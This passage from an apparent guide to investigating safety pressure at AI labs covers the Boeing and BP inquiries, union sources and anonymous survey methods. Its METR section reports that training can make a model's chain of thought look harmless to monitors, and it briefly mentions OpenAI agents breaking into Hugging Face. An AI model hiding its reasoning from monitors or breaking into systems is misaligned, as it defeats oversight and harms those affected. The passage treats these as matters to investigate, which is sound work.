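Its main finding about culture was a "disconnect" between senior managers and other staff. Boeing had written policies, created training courses and set up a reporting system called Speak Up. But many employees could not explain the company's safety culture programme or what it was for. They also doubted that Speak Up was anonymous and preferred to report problems to their managers. The panel could not confirm that anyone systematically recorded and resolved those informal reports.

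Not knowing the company's vocabulary is weak evidence of internal pressure, since a mechanic can work safely without being able to define "Just Culture". Boeing employees who approve designs and carry out inspections on the FAA's behalf gave more relevant evidence. The concerns they raise can delay Boeing's work and cost it money. Some told the panel that their leaders had begun to treat them differently, or had changed their assignments without their asking. The panel concluded that a reorganisation had reduced the opportunities for retaliation, but that managers could still retaliate through salaries and the rankings that decide who is furloughed first.

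The panel also compared what people told it with documents showing how much priority safety received. Product safety made up about 4% of the annual bonus awarded to Boeing executives for 2022. During the review, the company changed its safety policy from "we make safety our top priority" to "safety is our foundation". Interviewers could ask managers at each level what they understood by the new wording, which doesn't prove that anything changed in practice.

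Staff outside Boeing's two main sites in Washington state, Renton and Everett, felt less supported when doing work for the FAA. The panel plausibly connected this to physical distance and poorer communication. But the difference could also be due to Washington's joint safety reporting programme, which involved Boeing, the machinists' union and the FAA and had no equivalent at some other sites. To separate these explanations, an investigator could compare people with the same job at remote sites with and without such a programme.

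The panel's methods had several weaknesses that an inquiry at an AI lab could avoid:

- Its account of its methods does not explain how it selected interviewees. The 250 may or may not be a fair sample, and readers cannot tell how many worked at each site.
- Boeing arranged the logistics, and some interviewees mentioned a briefing from its lawyers beforehand. Some panel members thought that employees treated the interviews as an audit.
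- The panel drew up its criteria for judging the answers after the interviews. Had it done so beforehand, there would have been less risk of fitting the criteria to what it had heard.
- The findings mostly use words such as "many" and "some". "Nineteen of 24 inspectors" would tell readers much more.

The panel also interviewed FAA staff, and one of its members managed the FAA office that oversaw Boeing. The law required a member with that kind of experience, and the panel did criticise the regulator. Even so, an FAA inspector might have been reluctant to complain about a superior to a panel that included an FAA manager.

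None of this casts doubt on the broad finding of a gap between managers and staff, because the union surveys also found that many employees knew little about the safety programme. The FAA's *Review Panel’s Final Report on Organization Designation Authorizations (ODA)* (2024) accepted all 53 panel recommendations, including those addressed to the FAA. But the panel was not investigating specific incidents, so its interviews cannot show whether a particular manager put a schedule ahead of safety on a given day.

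### METR's interviews at Anthropic

The closest published example at an AI lab was much smaller and concerned a model rather than managers. In 2025 Anthropic argued that Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 posed a very low risk of sabotage, meaning harmful actions that a model takes on its own and that contribute to a later catastrophe. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) describes how METR checked Anthropic's argument.

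METR first sent Anthropic a list of assumptions and asked it to confirm or deny each one, with a short explanation. It then asked to interview employees who had not seen the company's answers. This is a good way to detect a misleading official account, because these employees can't repeat what they haven't seen. Anthropic posted an open call for knowledgeable volunteers on its internal Slack and allowed METR to contact them and other employees privately for one-to-one interviews.

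By the time of publication, METR had interviewed one volunteer and noticed no substantial inconsistencies between that person's beliefs and the company's answers. This is weak evidence, because even a randomly selected interviewee would have only a 5% chance of knowing about something that 5% of staff know.

METR learned more by asking Anthropic follow-up questions, including one about the model's chain of thought, the written reasoning it produces before answering. Developers read this reasoning for signs of bad intentions, but training can teach a model to make it look harmless. Anthropic first replied that its training had put negligible pressure on the chain of thought. When METR asked for details, Anthropic looked again, found that the pressure may not have been negligible, and revised parts of its report. METR staff later said their questions had helped Anthropic notice internal miscommunications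 about its training methods.

Staff answered some of METR's follow-up questions in calls and others in writing. The review does not attribute the correction to an interview, so it is better evidence for the value of persistent questioning than for the value of interviews. It does show that confusion inside a company can lead to a wrong official answer without anyone lying. If the head of safety and the testers give different accounts of a cancelled test, an investigator should consider that possibility before concluding that there is a cover-up.

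METR has since asked for interviews in more serious cases. After OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, METR proposed that independent researchers investigating such incidents should be able to interview staff, run the models involved and read complete transcripts, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*. Those interviews would mainly be about why a model misbehaved, but an inquiry into pressure on staff could use the same access to ask who had wanted more time to test it.

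METR also asked Anthropic to let its employees read the company's answers. Staff who see an official answer can point out mistakes that no outsider would notice. An investigator should show staff these answers after interviewing them privately, since reading the company's version first may change how they remember events.

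## Using unions and staff groups as sources

Some employees who would ignore an investigator's invitation will talk to a union official they already know. Unions in other industries have supplied inquiries with witnesses and documents for decades, and the panel on Boeing used surveys by two unions. AI labs have far fewer union members, so an investigator there will more often deal with campaign groups and group chats.

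### What a union contact can supply

| What the contact can supply | Why it helps | Its limit |
|---|---|---|
| Introductions away from work | An official can reach a member at home, without using company email or calendars | Members chose to join, and the official chooses which of them to ask |
| Grievances (formal complaints) from several sites | The union may be the only body outside management that sees them together | A busy representative produces more complaints, and members may copy a template |
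| Safety representatives' records | They are dated, and usually older than the inquiry | They mostly cover risks to staff, such as overwork |
| A public voice | The union can make a complaint in its own name when a member is afraid to | The union has bargaining aims, and may know only what one member told it |

Grievance counts are hard to interpret without membership figures. If 200 members in London file 12 grievances about launch deadlines and 25 members in Zurich file five, London has more grievances, but Zurich has a higher rate, at 20% compared with 6%. Zurich's rate may still be higher because its representative is more energetic, not because staff there face more pressure.

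Safety representatives' records can help indirectly. In the UK, a recognised union (one that the employer accepts as negotiating for staff) can appoint representatives who inspect the workplace and look into complaints. They deal with health and safety at work, so their files are unlikely to mention a cancelled test of whether a model could help someone make biological weapons. But a dated note that testers were working until midnight would support a claim that managers had shortened the schedule.

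Union members can also hold different views from their colleagues. UK staff at the games company Rockstar voted 75.3% to 24.7% against recognising a union in November 2026, on a turnout of 93.2%, according to Inquisitr's *Rockstar Games' U.K. staff vote 75.3% against union recognition* (2026). Some who voted no may have shared the union's complaints but disliked its remedy. Even so, an investigator who had spoken only to members would have badly misjudged the workforce.

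Several accounts may also come from one person. Sofia Liguori, a research engineer who took part in the union effort at Google DeepMind, resigned in October 2026 over Google's military work. She spoke to the BBC, The Intercept, Democracy Now! and Steinhorn (2026), in *DeepMind Employees Have Leverage*. If a union briefing also relied on her account, an investigator could mistake it and the four interviews for five independent sources. Liguori worked on electricity grids, according to HR NEWS's *The DeepMind Engineer Who Quit Over Gaza*. She has first-hand knowledge of her contract and the protests she organised, but probably not of the military projects.

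### Unions at the labs

Of the leading labs, Google DeepMind is the closest to having a recognised union, at its London office. In May 2026, members of the Communication Workers Union (CWU) there voted by 98% to seek recognition, according to CWU's *Google AI Workers to Enter Union Recognition Talks* (2026). The union did not say how many people voted. The Financial Times had reported in April 2025 that about 300 staff were seeking to unionise. If membership were still 300 and everyone had voted, 98% would be 294 people, about a quarter of the 1,200 staff the union now hopes to represent.

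Google declined to voluntarily recognise the CWU and its partner union, Unite, but agreed to talks through Acas, the state-backed conciliation service. Steinhorn reported on 1 December that a ballot of all 1,200 was approaching.

The DeepMind campaign is mainly about military contracts. The staff want Google to stop the Israeli and US militaries using its AI and to restore its promise not to build weapons or surveillance tools, according to Computer Weekly's *Google AI workers vote to unionise over IDF and US military tech*. They also want an independent ethics body and a right to refuse work on moral grounds. The staff do not allege in these demands that managers cut safety tests short, though an ethics body might hear such a complaint.

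Recognition would not necessarily give the union a say over testing either. LBC's *Google agrees to talks with UK DeepMind staff over calls to unionise* reports that the formal request covers pay, hours and holidays, and that business strategy and corporate governance are understood to be out of scope. So a recognised union could probably get testers' overtime figures more easily than launch meeting minutes.

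Elsewhere at Google in the UK, unions have concentrated on jobs and pay. Unite's *Campaign for union recognition at Google launched* cites the mass layoffs of 2023, pay, and the company's disciplinary and grievance processes. UA.News' *Google to grant union access to 7,000 employees* reports that a third union, Prospect, has an agreement to meet about 7,000 Google staff in the company's offices, but that the agreement excludes DeepMind. Prospect has a similar agreement with Meta. Such agreements let a union recruit staff but don't give it the right to negotiate for them. An investigator should meet Prospect's members away from the office, since colleagues can see who walks into a union meeting there.

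The Central Arbitration Committee, a UK public body, can decide disputes between employers and unions over recognition. Its case managers often compare the union's membership list with the employer's staff list in confidence, and the published decision may give the result, which is better evidence of support than the union's own figure. The committee's *CAC Outcome* (2025) lists an application by Unite and the CWU concerning Google UK, but Google told Fortune in May 2026 that it still had no recognised union in the UK.

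In the US, the Alphabet Workers Union has members among Google's employees and contractors but does not bargain for Google's whole workforce. In recent years it has put its membership at over 1,000, well under 1% of Alphabet's staff. More than 4,500 employees signed the union's July 2026 petition for better severance and for voluntary exits before compulsory layoffs. Mint's *Google layoffs* reports that union leaders said this concern about layoffs differed from earlier protests over military contracts and responsible AI.

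The union's demand in the petition for an end to performance ratings that workers say depend on quotas could matter to an inquiry into internal pressure. Google denies forcing any particular distribution of ratings, according to TechSpot's *Over 4,500 Google workers demand layoff protections*. If managers did have to give a fixed number of low ratings, they might give one to a tester who had delayed a launch, though nobody appears to have alleged that this happened.

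No union is publicly known to be recognised at OpenAI or Anthropic. In May, the DeepMind staff hoped to be the first at any frontier lab to unionise. By December, Steinhorn had only a second-hand report, from a DeepMind employee, that some people at Anthropic were interested in organising. The same employee thought US staff worried more about AI's threat to humanity than about military contracts.

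### Informal groups and open letters

The Coalition of Concerned AI Staff is the group whose aims relate most closely to internal pressure. Pamela Mishkin, a former OpenAI employee, announced it in September 2026. It wants to help workers collectively "hold a company to its safety commitments", according to a New York Times article in The Irish Times. It has not published a membership figure. A group like this could introduce an investigator to former staff at several labs, but it attracts people who are already worried, and it has no legal right to see a company's files.

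Members of a staff group may have discussed their accounts with each other. After Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic, one employee wrote in a staff group chat, "It's what we've all been saying." That suggests his worries were common in the chat. But long discussion can blend people's memories, as it can in group interviews. Some staff joked that they had lost count of the letters they had signed and private chats they had joined, so adding up the supporters of different campaigns would count many people several times.

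Prominent researchers may have less to fear than other staff. *OpenAI and Anthropic Are Facing Pressure From Within* (International Business Times, 2026) reports that labs have paid the most sought-after researchers up to hundreds of millions of dollars and given them considerable freedom to speak. If these researchers dominate a staff group, its members may know little about the pressure on a contract tester whom the company could replace in a week.

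The largest show of concern so far is "Pacing the Frontier", a July 2026 open letter with 1,386 signatures. The signatories asked only for government support for tools to regulate the pace of AI development, but Clubic's *Comment les chercheurs de Google se battent pour révéler au monde* describes the letter as a demand for a collective slowdown. The article also mentions a March letter in which nearly 1,000 Google and OpenAI staff opposed mass surveillance and autonomous weapons.

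The signatures on "Pacing the Frontier" show that many insiders worry about the industry's speed. They are evidence of pressure inside a particular company only if staff under pressure are more likely to sign than their colleagues, and there is little reason to assume that. An engineer at a careful lab might sign because she fears a careless rival, while a tester who had just lost an argument with his manager might avoid signing anything. Anthropic's chief executive also signed, so a signature need not be a complaint about the signatory's own company. An investigator can approach signatories as possible witnesses, but should ask them about specific launches.

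### The Boeing engineers' union

In April 2024 SPEEA, the union for many of Boeing's engineers, made a claim of this kind against the company. It said Boeing had penalised two members who checked designs on behalf of the aviation regulator, the FAA. According to the union, the two engineers insisted in 2022 that Boeing redo some engineering analysis for its 777 and 787 aircraft. Managers objected because of the cost and possible delays, but gave way after the FAA backed the engineers. The engineers then received identical negative performance reviews.

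Boeing denied retaliating. It said its investigators had reviewed documents, interviewed more than a dozen witnesses and found the allegations unsubstantiated. Boeing did not give SPEEA the investigators' report, so the union tried to obtain it by filing a charge with the National Labor Relations Board, the US agency that enforces labour law.

The union's account is unusually easy to test because it includes a technical dispute, a decision by the regulator and two written reviews. An outsider would want to compare the reviews with the engineers' earlier ones and with those of colleagues who had not objected. Identical reviews might mean that managers agreed to punish both engineers, or that one manager copied some text. Boeing's investigators may have checked all this, but the public cannot tell without seeing the report.

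The charge was about access to the report, so a ruling for SPEEA would not have established that Boeing retaliated. SPEEA could bring it because it is a recognised union, and US employers generally have to give such unions information relevant to a grievance. The Coalition of Concerned AI Staff could not make the same demand of OpenAI.

The expert panel had reported similar complaints two months earlier, but it may have interviewed the same two engineers, so its report may not be independent corroboration.

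### Whom labour law protects

In the US, the National Labor Relations Act protects most private-sector employees who act together over pay or working conditions, even if they have no union. Two testers who jointly complain to an investigator about compulsory night shifts before a launch would normally qualify. The Act leaves out several groups who might know a lot about a launch:

- Supervisors, meaning people who use their own judgement to hire, discipline, assign or direct others. The leader of a testing team may be one, whatever her job title.
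- Managers who set or carry out company policy at their own discretion.
- Independent contractors. Staff whom an agency employs are usually covered.

Whether the Act protects a complaint also depends on its subject. In 2004 the Board decided that the Act did not protect two nurses who had called a state hotline about the heat in a nursing home, because they were concerned about the residents and not their own working conditions. By that reasoning, testers who warn only that a model could harm the public may have to rely on whistleblower laws, which also have gaps.

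UK law protects workers from punishment for belonging to an independent trade union or taking part in its activities at an appropriate time, usually outside working hours. It covers supervisors but not people who are genuinely self-employed. Membership of an informal campaign group doesn't bring this protection, and union membership doesn't protect everything a member does. A DeepMind researcher in the CWU's technology branch claims that Google unfairly dismissed him after he protested against its work for Israel, according to tportal's *Pobuna u Googleovu AI carstvu*. Google disputes his claims.

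Contracts can deter staff from speaking out even when the law protects them. Some DeepMind researchers in Britain have contracts that bar them from criticising the company for life. UK law voids such a term to the extent that it would stop a protected disclosure, which is a report of certain kinds of wrongdoing or danger that meets the legal conditions. A Google executive told staff on 30 October 2026 that the company would not enforce the clause against people who leave, but existing contracts had not changed by early November, according to International Business Times UK's *Google Researchers Protest Lifetime Gag They Say Could Silence Criticism*. A union can publicly criticise a launch without attributing the criticism to a member. Members should take legal advice before giving the union confidential documents, because doing so is not automatically a protected disclosure.

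### Following up a union lead

Suppose an official tells an investigator that nine members at a lab have complained about shortened safety tests.

1. The investigator records the claim as a lead and asks how the official learned of it. They also ask what the union is currently seeking, since a ballot or pay claim may affect which complaints it passes on and when.
2. The official forwards an invitation to all nine, who decide for themselves whether to reply. The official does not hand over names without permission or learn who accepted.
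3. The investigator asks each member what they saw and whether anyone helped write the complaint. An early note in the member's own words is worth more than a polished statement by the union.
4. The investigator groups the accounts by event and original witness. If five of the nine were repeating what they heard at a union meeting and four saw tests cut on three launches, the inquiry has four witnesses to three events. The union is not a fifth.
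5. The investigator looks for evidence that did not come through the union, such as test logs and interviews with non-members, including the random sample. Requests to the company cover several launches and do not mention the union.
6. The published report attributes the claim to the people who saw the events. If none of them will talk and no record supports the claim, the report can say that the union made an allegation which the inquiry could not corroborate.

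## Surveying staff about pressure

A union official may know of nine testers who complained about shortened tests, and interviews may confirm that four of them saw it happen. The investigator still won't know whether four people at the lab had this experience or a hundred did. A survey of all staff can estimate the number, and it reaches people who would never agree to an interview. But if 60 people tick a box to say that a manager asked them to skip a test, the investigator can't follow up by asking what the test was for.

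### Asking about events

Many staff surveys ask about attitudes, for example whether people agree that "safety comes first here". The answers are hard to interpret. An engineer with high standards may disagree even at a careful lab, while one who has never seen a test plan may agree at a careless lab. Answers to questions about events depend less on personal standards, and records can confirm some of them.

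| Attitude question | Event question |
|---|---|
| Does safety come first at this company? | In the last six months, did anyone ask you to skip or shorten a test that was in the written plan? |
| Do you feel pressure to meet launch dates? | Did you ask for more testing time before a launch? If so, did you get it? |
| Do managers welcome safety concerns? | Did you raise a safety concern about a launch? If so, did anyone reply? |
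| Are people afraid to speak up? | Did you have a safety concern that you decided not to raise? |

Anyone who answers yes to the first event question should see a short list of reasons they might have been given, such as a duplicate test, a broken tool or lack of time. Otherwise the survey will count sensible changes of plan as pressure.

Investigators also have to find out which respondents could have faced the pressure. If 30 of 600 respondents say that someone asked them to skip a test, that is 5% of respondents. But if only 100 of the 600 ran any tests in that period, it is 30% of those who could have been asked. Several respondents may also be describing the same test, so the survey estimates how many people were asked to skip a test, not how many tests the company skipped.

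People remember events better than dates, so when asked about the last six months, they may include something from eight months ago. Asking about the period since a launch that everyone remembers ("since the release of the spring model") helps reduce this error.

*Monitoring Harassment in Organizations* (Boudreau, Chassang and colleagues, 2024) asked garment workers in Bangladesh whether, in the past year, their line supervisor had done any of several specific things against their will, such as hitting or threatening them. The paper also cites an earlier survey of 1,500 garment workers, in which 20.1% reported witnessing physical harassment but only 1.1% reported experiencing it. Several people can witness one incident, which explains some of the gap, but victims may also have kept quiet. A survey at an AI lab should ask about both witnessed and experienced pressure, and report the answers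 separately.

Investigators still need to ask some attitude questions, because internal pressure includes what staff expect to happen to them. An investigator could ask, "If you delayed a launch to finish a test, how would it affect your next performance review?"

### People who don't answer

Suppose a lab has 800 staff, 500 of them answer, and 100 of those say that someone asked them to skip a test. The headline figure is 20%. If none of the 300 staff who didn't answer had the same experience, the true figure is 12.5%, and if all of them did, it is 50%. The usual margin of error does not cover this uncertainty, because it assumes that the people who answered are a random sample.

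Both extremes are unlikely, but as with interviews, the people who decline may differ from those who take part. Testers under the most pressure may have no time for a survey.

The best remedy for nonresponse bias is a high response rate. It helps if the survey takes ten minutes, staff can complete it on their own phones, and an outside firm runs it. The firm can give each employee a single-use code and store the list of used codes separately from the answers, so it can remind people who haven't replied without knowing what anyone said. It can also compare respondents with the payroll list by office and job, and telephone a random sample of those who never replied.

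In the Bangladesh survey, callers never reached a third of the workers on their list, even after repeated attempts. Boudreau and colleagues report that most of these workers had switched off their phones or did not pick up, and that very few openly refused. But some who did not pick up may have been avoiding the survey.

### BP's five US refineries

In March 2005 an explosion at BP's refinery in Texas City killed 15 people and injured more than 170. The US Chemical Safety and Hazard Investigation Board urged BP to commission an outside review of its safety culture. The resulting BP U.S. Refineries Independent Safety Review Panel (2007) is usually called the Baker Panel, after its chairman, former US Secretary of State James Baker.

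The panel wanted to assess process safety, which means preventing fires, explosions and toxic leaks. BP had wrongly taken a declining rate of personal injuries, such as those from slips and falls, as a sign that process safety was acceptable. The panel found no existing questionnaire on the subject, so it wrote one with 65 statements. Workers could agree, tend to agree, tend to disagree, disagree, or choose a question mark if they had no opinion. Some statements were favourable to the refinery and others unfavourable, so a worker who agreed with everything would not look uniformly content.

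A research firm ran the survey at all five refineries over two weeks in May 2006, on paper and online. Workers first saw a video in which the head of the federal agency, the president of the main union and Baker encouraged them to take part. Of 10,298 employees and contractors, 7,451 (72%) responded. The response rate ranged from 65% at Whiting to 76% at Texas City.

The table gives the percentage of favourable answers to three statements, among employees whose jobs probably exposed them to process hazards.

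| Favourable answer | Toledo | Texas City | Carson | Whiting | Cherry Point |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The refinery's culture encourages people to raise process safety concerns | 67 | 72 | 86 | 87 | 95 |
| Workers do bother to report minor incidents and near misses | 56 | 47 | 54 | 62 | 77 |
| Short-term financial goals do not compromise process safety | 54 | 56 | 80 | 69 | 83 |

The third statement is the closest to a question about safety priority, and the gap between Toledo and Cherry Point is 29 points. The panel and its staff also interviewed more than 700 people. The interviews matched the survey at the extremes, indicating a very strong culture at Cherry Point and weak or poor ones at Toledo and Texas City. The two methods agreed less well on the sites in between. Interviewees gave a better impression of Carson than of Whiting, but in the survey Carson's workers were less likely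 than Whiting's to say that colleagues reported minor incidents.

Even the best refinery looked different from different jobs. These are the percentages of favourable answers at Cherry Point:

| Group | The culture encourages raising concerns | I can influence process safety policies | Safety is not secondary to production in my work group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Operations managers | 93 | 98 | 83 |
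| Operators | 97 | 80 | 82 |
| Engineers | 96 | 95 | 91 |
| Maintenance technicians | 88 | 74 | 49 |
| Contractors | 84 | 66 | 39 |

Managers felt more influential than operators did, but the two groups gave almost the same answers about production. The bigger difference was between operators and maintenance staff. An average for the whole refinery would have hidden that difference, as an average for an AI lab might hide the views of contract testers.

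The low figures may partly reflect staff who had no opinion, rather than staff who answered unfavourably. For example, only 13% of contractors said they could not influence policy, while 22% chose the question mark.

Cherry Point also did badly on overtime. About half of its maintenance technicians and contractors said workers felt pressure from supervisors to work considerable overtime, compared with 28% of operators. In every group, more people cited workers' own loyalty to their units than pressure from supervisors. An AI lab's survey should make the same distinction, since a tester may stay until midnight out of loyalty, without a manager telling her to.

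The Baker Panel had no earlier survey at BP and no results from other companies to compare its figures with. It treated answers as perceptions, not facts, and thought BP's managers should pay particular attention when more than 25% of answers were unfavourable. The timing may have affected the results, since Texas City's workers answered 14 months after the explosion.

The survey helped least with the question closest to a claim of internal pressure, which was whether BP had ever intentionally withheld money from safety projects. Many workers thought that financial goals compromised safety, but the panel did not find enough information to answer that question. Statements about culture could hardly have settled it. Asking workers about events, such as whether BP had refused their request for a safety repair and what reason it gave, would have given the panel specific cases to investigate.

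### Comparing small offices

Before the survey, the Baker Panel promised workers that it would not produce statistics for any group of fewer than 15 people. This protects individuals but prevents some of the most useful comparisons. Three job groups, including maintenance planners, had fewer than 15 respondents at some refineries, so the panel generally did not report their answers separately.

An AI lab would have this problem with the staff whose answers matter most, since a safety team of seven falls below a minimum of 15 even if everyone responds. The investigator also has to prevent readers from working out the missing figures by subtraction. If a report gives results for all 60 people in an office and for the 53 who are not on the safety team, anyone can calculate the team's results. And if all 15 people in a group say yes, readers know how each of them answered, even though the group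 meets the minimum.

Small samples also give imprecise results. If three people in a random sample of 15 say yes, the estimate is 20%, but the true figure for the larger group could plausibly be from about 4% to 48%.

An investigator can combine testers from several offices into one group, or combine several small offices in the same country. They can also combine two or three surveys taken at different times if few people have joined or left. Each choice hides differences within the combined group, so an average of four offices can't show that one manager is the problem. If the investigator suspects a problem in one small team, private interviews with everyone on it are better than a survey.

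Boudreau and colleagues tested whether workers would report more harassment if they weren't asked about their team and supervisor. They left out those questions for some workers, chosen at random. Reports did not increase significantly, and the omission made team statistics impossible. Leaving out the questions may have made little difference because the interviewers had called the workers on their own phones. At a lab, the investigator could ask staff for their office and function and let only the outside firm see the results for small groups.

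### Boeing's certification staff

In November 2016, Boeing surveyed the employees who do certification work for the FAA and asked them directly about pressure. More than 520 people took part, according to the House Transportation and Infrastructure Committee's *Final Committee Report* on the 737 MAX. Of the respondents who approve work for the FAA, 39% believed they had experienced undue pressure, and 80% of that group had encountered it more than once. In their comments, respondents mentioned heavy workloads, schedules, and the confusion of acting for both Boeing and the regulator.

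At a hearing in October 2019, Boeing's chief executive, Dennis Muilenburg, emphasised another result, that 97% of respondents understood how to report undue pressure. He said Boeing faced competitive pressure every day but never let it take priority over safety. The company's chief engineer said Boeing trained managers in how to treat these employees and had acted on the survey, and that the FAA had audited its actions and agreed with them.

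The 97% and the 39% are compatible, because an employee can know how to report a manager and still be afraid to do it. *From WSJ*, a copy of a Wall Street Journal article posted on a pilots' forum, says that more than 80% of respondents had confidence in the procedures for dealing with potential undue pressure, but 29% worried about the consequences of reporting it. The 29% is a better measure of a chilling effect than the share who had confidence in the procedures.

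"Undue pressure" is a vague phrase to use in a survey, since one employee may have meant an order to approve a faulty design and another too much work. The respondents also worked on a range of airliners, according to BloombergQuint's *Congress Eyes Internal Employee Survey in Boeing Max Probe*, so the survey can't show how many felt pressure over the 737 MAX.

In a 2021 FAA survey, 35% of the Boeing staff interviewed raised conflicts of interest or a lack of independence, according to Aviación al Día's *FAA probing whether Boeing employees being pressured* (2021). This does not show a fall from the 39% in the earlier survey, because the two surveys measured different things.

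Congress got the 2016 survey from an individual, not through Boeing's formal production of documents, nearly three years after staff answered it. An investigator negotiating access to a lab should therefore ask for every staff survey that touches on safety or workload, including the questionnaires and response rates.

### Randomised response

Some staff won't admit to a sensitive experience however well the investigator protects their names. The statistician Stanley Warner suggested a way round this in 1965, which is to let chance determine some of the answers. In a later version of his idea, each employee privately rolls a die before answering a yes-or-no question:

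- On a one, she says yes, whatever the truth is.
- On a six, she says no, whatever the truth is.
- On any other number, she tells the truth.

She therefore answers truthfully with probability 2/3, and says yes or no on instruction with probability 1/6 each. Only she knows what she rolled, so a yes doesn't prove that anything happened to her. If *p* is the true share of staff who had the experience and *y* is the share who say yes, then on average

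*y* = (2/3)*p* + 1/6, so *p* = (*y* − 1/6) / (2/3).

Suppose 200 people answer and 30% say yes. The estimate is (0.30 − 1/6) / (2/3), which is 20%.

This protection makes the result less precise. The standard error of the 30% is √(0.30 × 0.70 / 200), or about 3.2 points. Dividing by 2/3 raises it to 4.9 points, which gives a 95% margin of error of about 9.5 points. A direct question that everyone answered honestly would have a margin of about 5.5 points. Matching that with the die would take about 590 people instead of 200.

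The method is worth using when people would otherwise lie. If 20% of staff had the experience and half of them denied it, a direct question would give about 10%, with a margin of about four points. The resulting range of 6% to 14% would be narrower than the method's but would miss the true figure.

The die protects employees only partly. In this example, an employee who says yes has a 56% chance of having had the experience, compared with 20% for an employee picked at random. A manager who saw the answers would therefore learn something, but couldn't be sure that any particular employee had had the experience.

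A bigger problem is that the method depends on people following an odd instruction. A loyal employee who rolls a one may refuse to say that her manager told her to skip a test when he didn't. If a random tenth of staff always say no, the share of yes answers falls from 30% to 27%, and the estimate falls from 20% to 15.5%. If fewer than a sixth of all answers are yes, the formula gives a negative number, which in a large survey is a sign that people are ignoring the die.

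Randomised response is also unsuitable for small offices. With 20 people and the same 30% of yes answers, the margin of error is about 30 percentage points.

### Hard garbling

The economists Sylvain Chassang and Gerard Padró i Miquel developed a related approach, *hard garbling*, in a 2018 paper on whistleblowing. Employees answer normally, and the survey system records every yes as a yes but also records a fixed share of the no answers as yes. Nobody who reads the records can tell whether a particular yes came from the employee. Unlike the die, this method never requires anyone to give a false answer.

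If the system turns 20% of no answers into yes, and a share *y* of the recorded answers are yes, the estimate is (*y* − 0.2) / 0.8. When 36% of the recorded answers are yes, the estimate is 20%. With 200 people, the margin of error is about 8.3 points, slightly smaller than with the die. As with the die, a recorded yes has a 56% chance of being genuine. A recorded no must be genuine, but that poses little risk to an employee who says nothing happened.

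Boudreau and colleagues tested hard garbling with a large clothing manufacturer in Bangladesh whose senior managers suspected they were hearing about only a small part of the harassment in its factories. The researchers surveyed 2,245 workers at two plants by phone, randomly assigning each to direct questions or hard garbling. Callers told the hard garbling group that the system would record at least one in every five responses as yes, so nobody who complained would be alone. They asked two true-or-false questions to check that workers had understood. All the workers knew that senior managers would see the overall results.

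| Type of harassment | Yes answers to a direct question | Increase with hard garbling |
|---|---|---|
| Threats | 9.9% | 4.5 points |
| Physical harassment | 1.5% | 4.4 points |
| Sexual harassment | 1.8% | 4.8 points |

The researchers subtracted the answers that the system changed, so the increases are estimates of what workers reported. According to the abstract by Boudreau and colleagues, reports of physical harassment rose by 290%, sexual harassment by 271% and threats by 45%. The first two percentages are so large partly because very few workers said yes when asked directly. All three increases are uncertain, with 95% margins of error of roughly four points.

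The results suggest that direct questions miss a lot of harassment, but nobody knew the true rate, so the extra reports could include mistakes or false accusations. The system protects workers who falsely answer yes as much as those who truthfully answer yes. The authors warn that, over time, workers might start to accuse managers who behave well, and managers might punish suspected complainants more severely. They say the method needs more testing.

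Because the researchers had kept most workers' team details, they could also check whether a few managers were responsible. They found that harassment was not limited to a minority of managers and that victims were often isolated within their teams. At an AI lab, the same analysis could help distinguish one bad manager from a company-wide problem, if the lab had enough teams.

The method may work less well at a lab, because AI researchers may distrust any software that sees their real answers, even for a moment. The investigator could publish the code and have an outside firm run it.

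Investigators could usefully ask a random half of the staff directly and use hard garbling for the other half. If 5% reported pressure when asked directly and the garbled answers gave an estimate of 15%, the difference would roughly measure how many people were keeping quiet. With 400 people in each half, the margin of error on that difference would be about six points, so the difference would probably be real. With 150 in each, the margin would be about ten points, and the investigators could not be confident that there was any difference.

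### Whether survey scores match safety performance

A survey can measure staff perceptions reliably and still be a poor guide to how safe a workplace is. Morrow, Koves and Barnes (2014), in *Exploring the Relationship between Safety Culture and Safety Performance in U.S. Nuclear Power Operations*, used survey answers from about 2,900 employees at 63 sites, nearly every nuclear power site in the US. They compared each site's scores with measures of its performance, such as unplanned reactor shutdowns and the regulator's inspection findings. Sites where staff rated the safety culture more highly tended to perform better, but the correlations were mostly modest.

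Thousands of people answered, but the comparison is between only 63 sites, so a correlation of −0.3 between survey scores and shutdowns could plausibly reflect a true value anywhere from about −0.5 to almost zero. Even if −0.3 were right, survey scores would account for only 9% of the variation in shutdowns between sites. Researchers who compare several parts of a survey with several performance measures should also expect a few correlations to look significant by chance.

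The correlations don't show that a better culture caused better performance. Staff have good reason to lower their opinion of a plant's culture just after three unplanned shutdowns. A newer plant or a richer owner could improve both the scores and the performance. Inspectors may also look harder for faults at a plant with a poor reputation. A stronger test would check whether changes in a plant's scores came before changes in its performance, though even that could not rule out every other explanation.

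AI labs lack even the performance measures that nuclear plants have. They don't publish a common count of near misses, and a lab that tests less may find fewer problems and so look safer. An investigator would do better to check what staff report about events against test records than to treat a high score on a safety culture survey as evidence of safety.

### Surveys at AI labs

It is unclear whether any AI lab has published a staff survey comparable to BP's or Boeing's. Anthropic questioned 16 employees about Claude Opus 4.6, and in 2025 it published a survey of 132 of its engineers and researchers about how AI was changing their work. So at least one lab can survey its staff and is willing to publish some results, but neither survey was designed to find out whether managers had pressed anyone to skip a test.

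Such a survey could also show whether labs keep their promises. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) assessed the published safety policies of 12 AI companies and found that vague commitments made it hard for outsiders to tell whether the companies had kept them. Staff are in a better position to know. A survey could quote a commitment and ask staff who worked on the last launch whether the company had met it, with "I can't tell what it requires" as one of the answers.

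The panel published its questionnaire and the survey results, so BP's workers could read what the survey had found. For *The Impact of the BP Baker Report*, Rodriguez and colleagues (2011) surveyed 384 subscribers to a process safety mailing list two years after the panel's report came out. Respondents thought the report's findings applied to other plants, but said that few organisations had used the questionnaire.

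The access agreement with a lab should let the investigator publish the questions, each office's response rate, and the results for every group that meets the minimum size.

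## Checking testimony against company records

Suppose one in five testers say in a survey that a manager asked them to skip a test. The company's records may show which tests never ran and who approved the launch without them. They may instead show that the tests did run without the testers knowing.

### What each record can show

| Record | Form of pressure | What it can show | How it can mislead |
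|---|---|---|---|
| Evaluation logs | Direct instruction; shortened schedule | Which tests ran, when, and on which version of the model | A crashed run can look like a finished one, and experts who test by hand may leave no log |
| Launch calendar, with its edit history | Shortened schedule | When somebody set the launch date, and who moved it | The first date may have been a placeholder |
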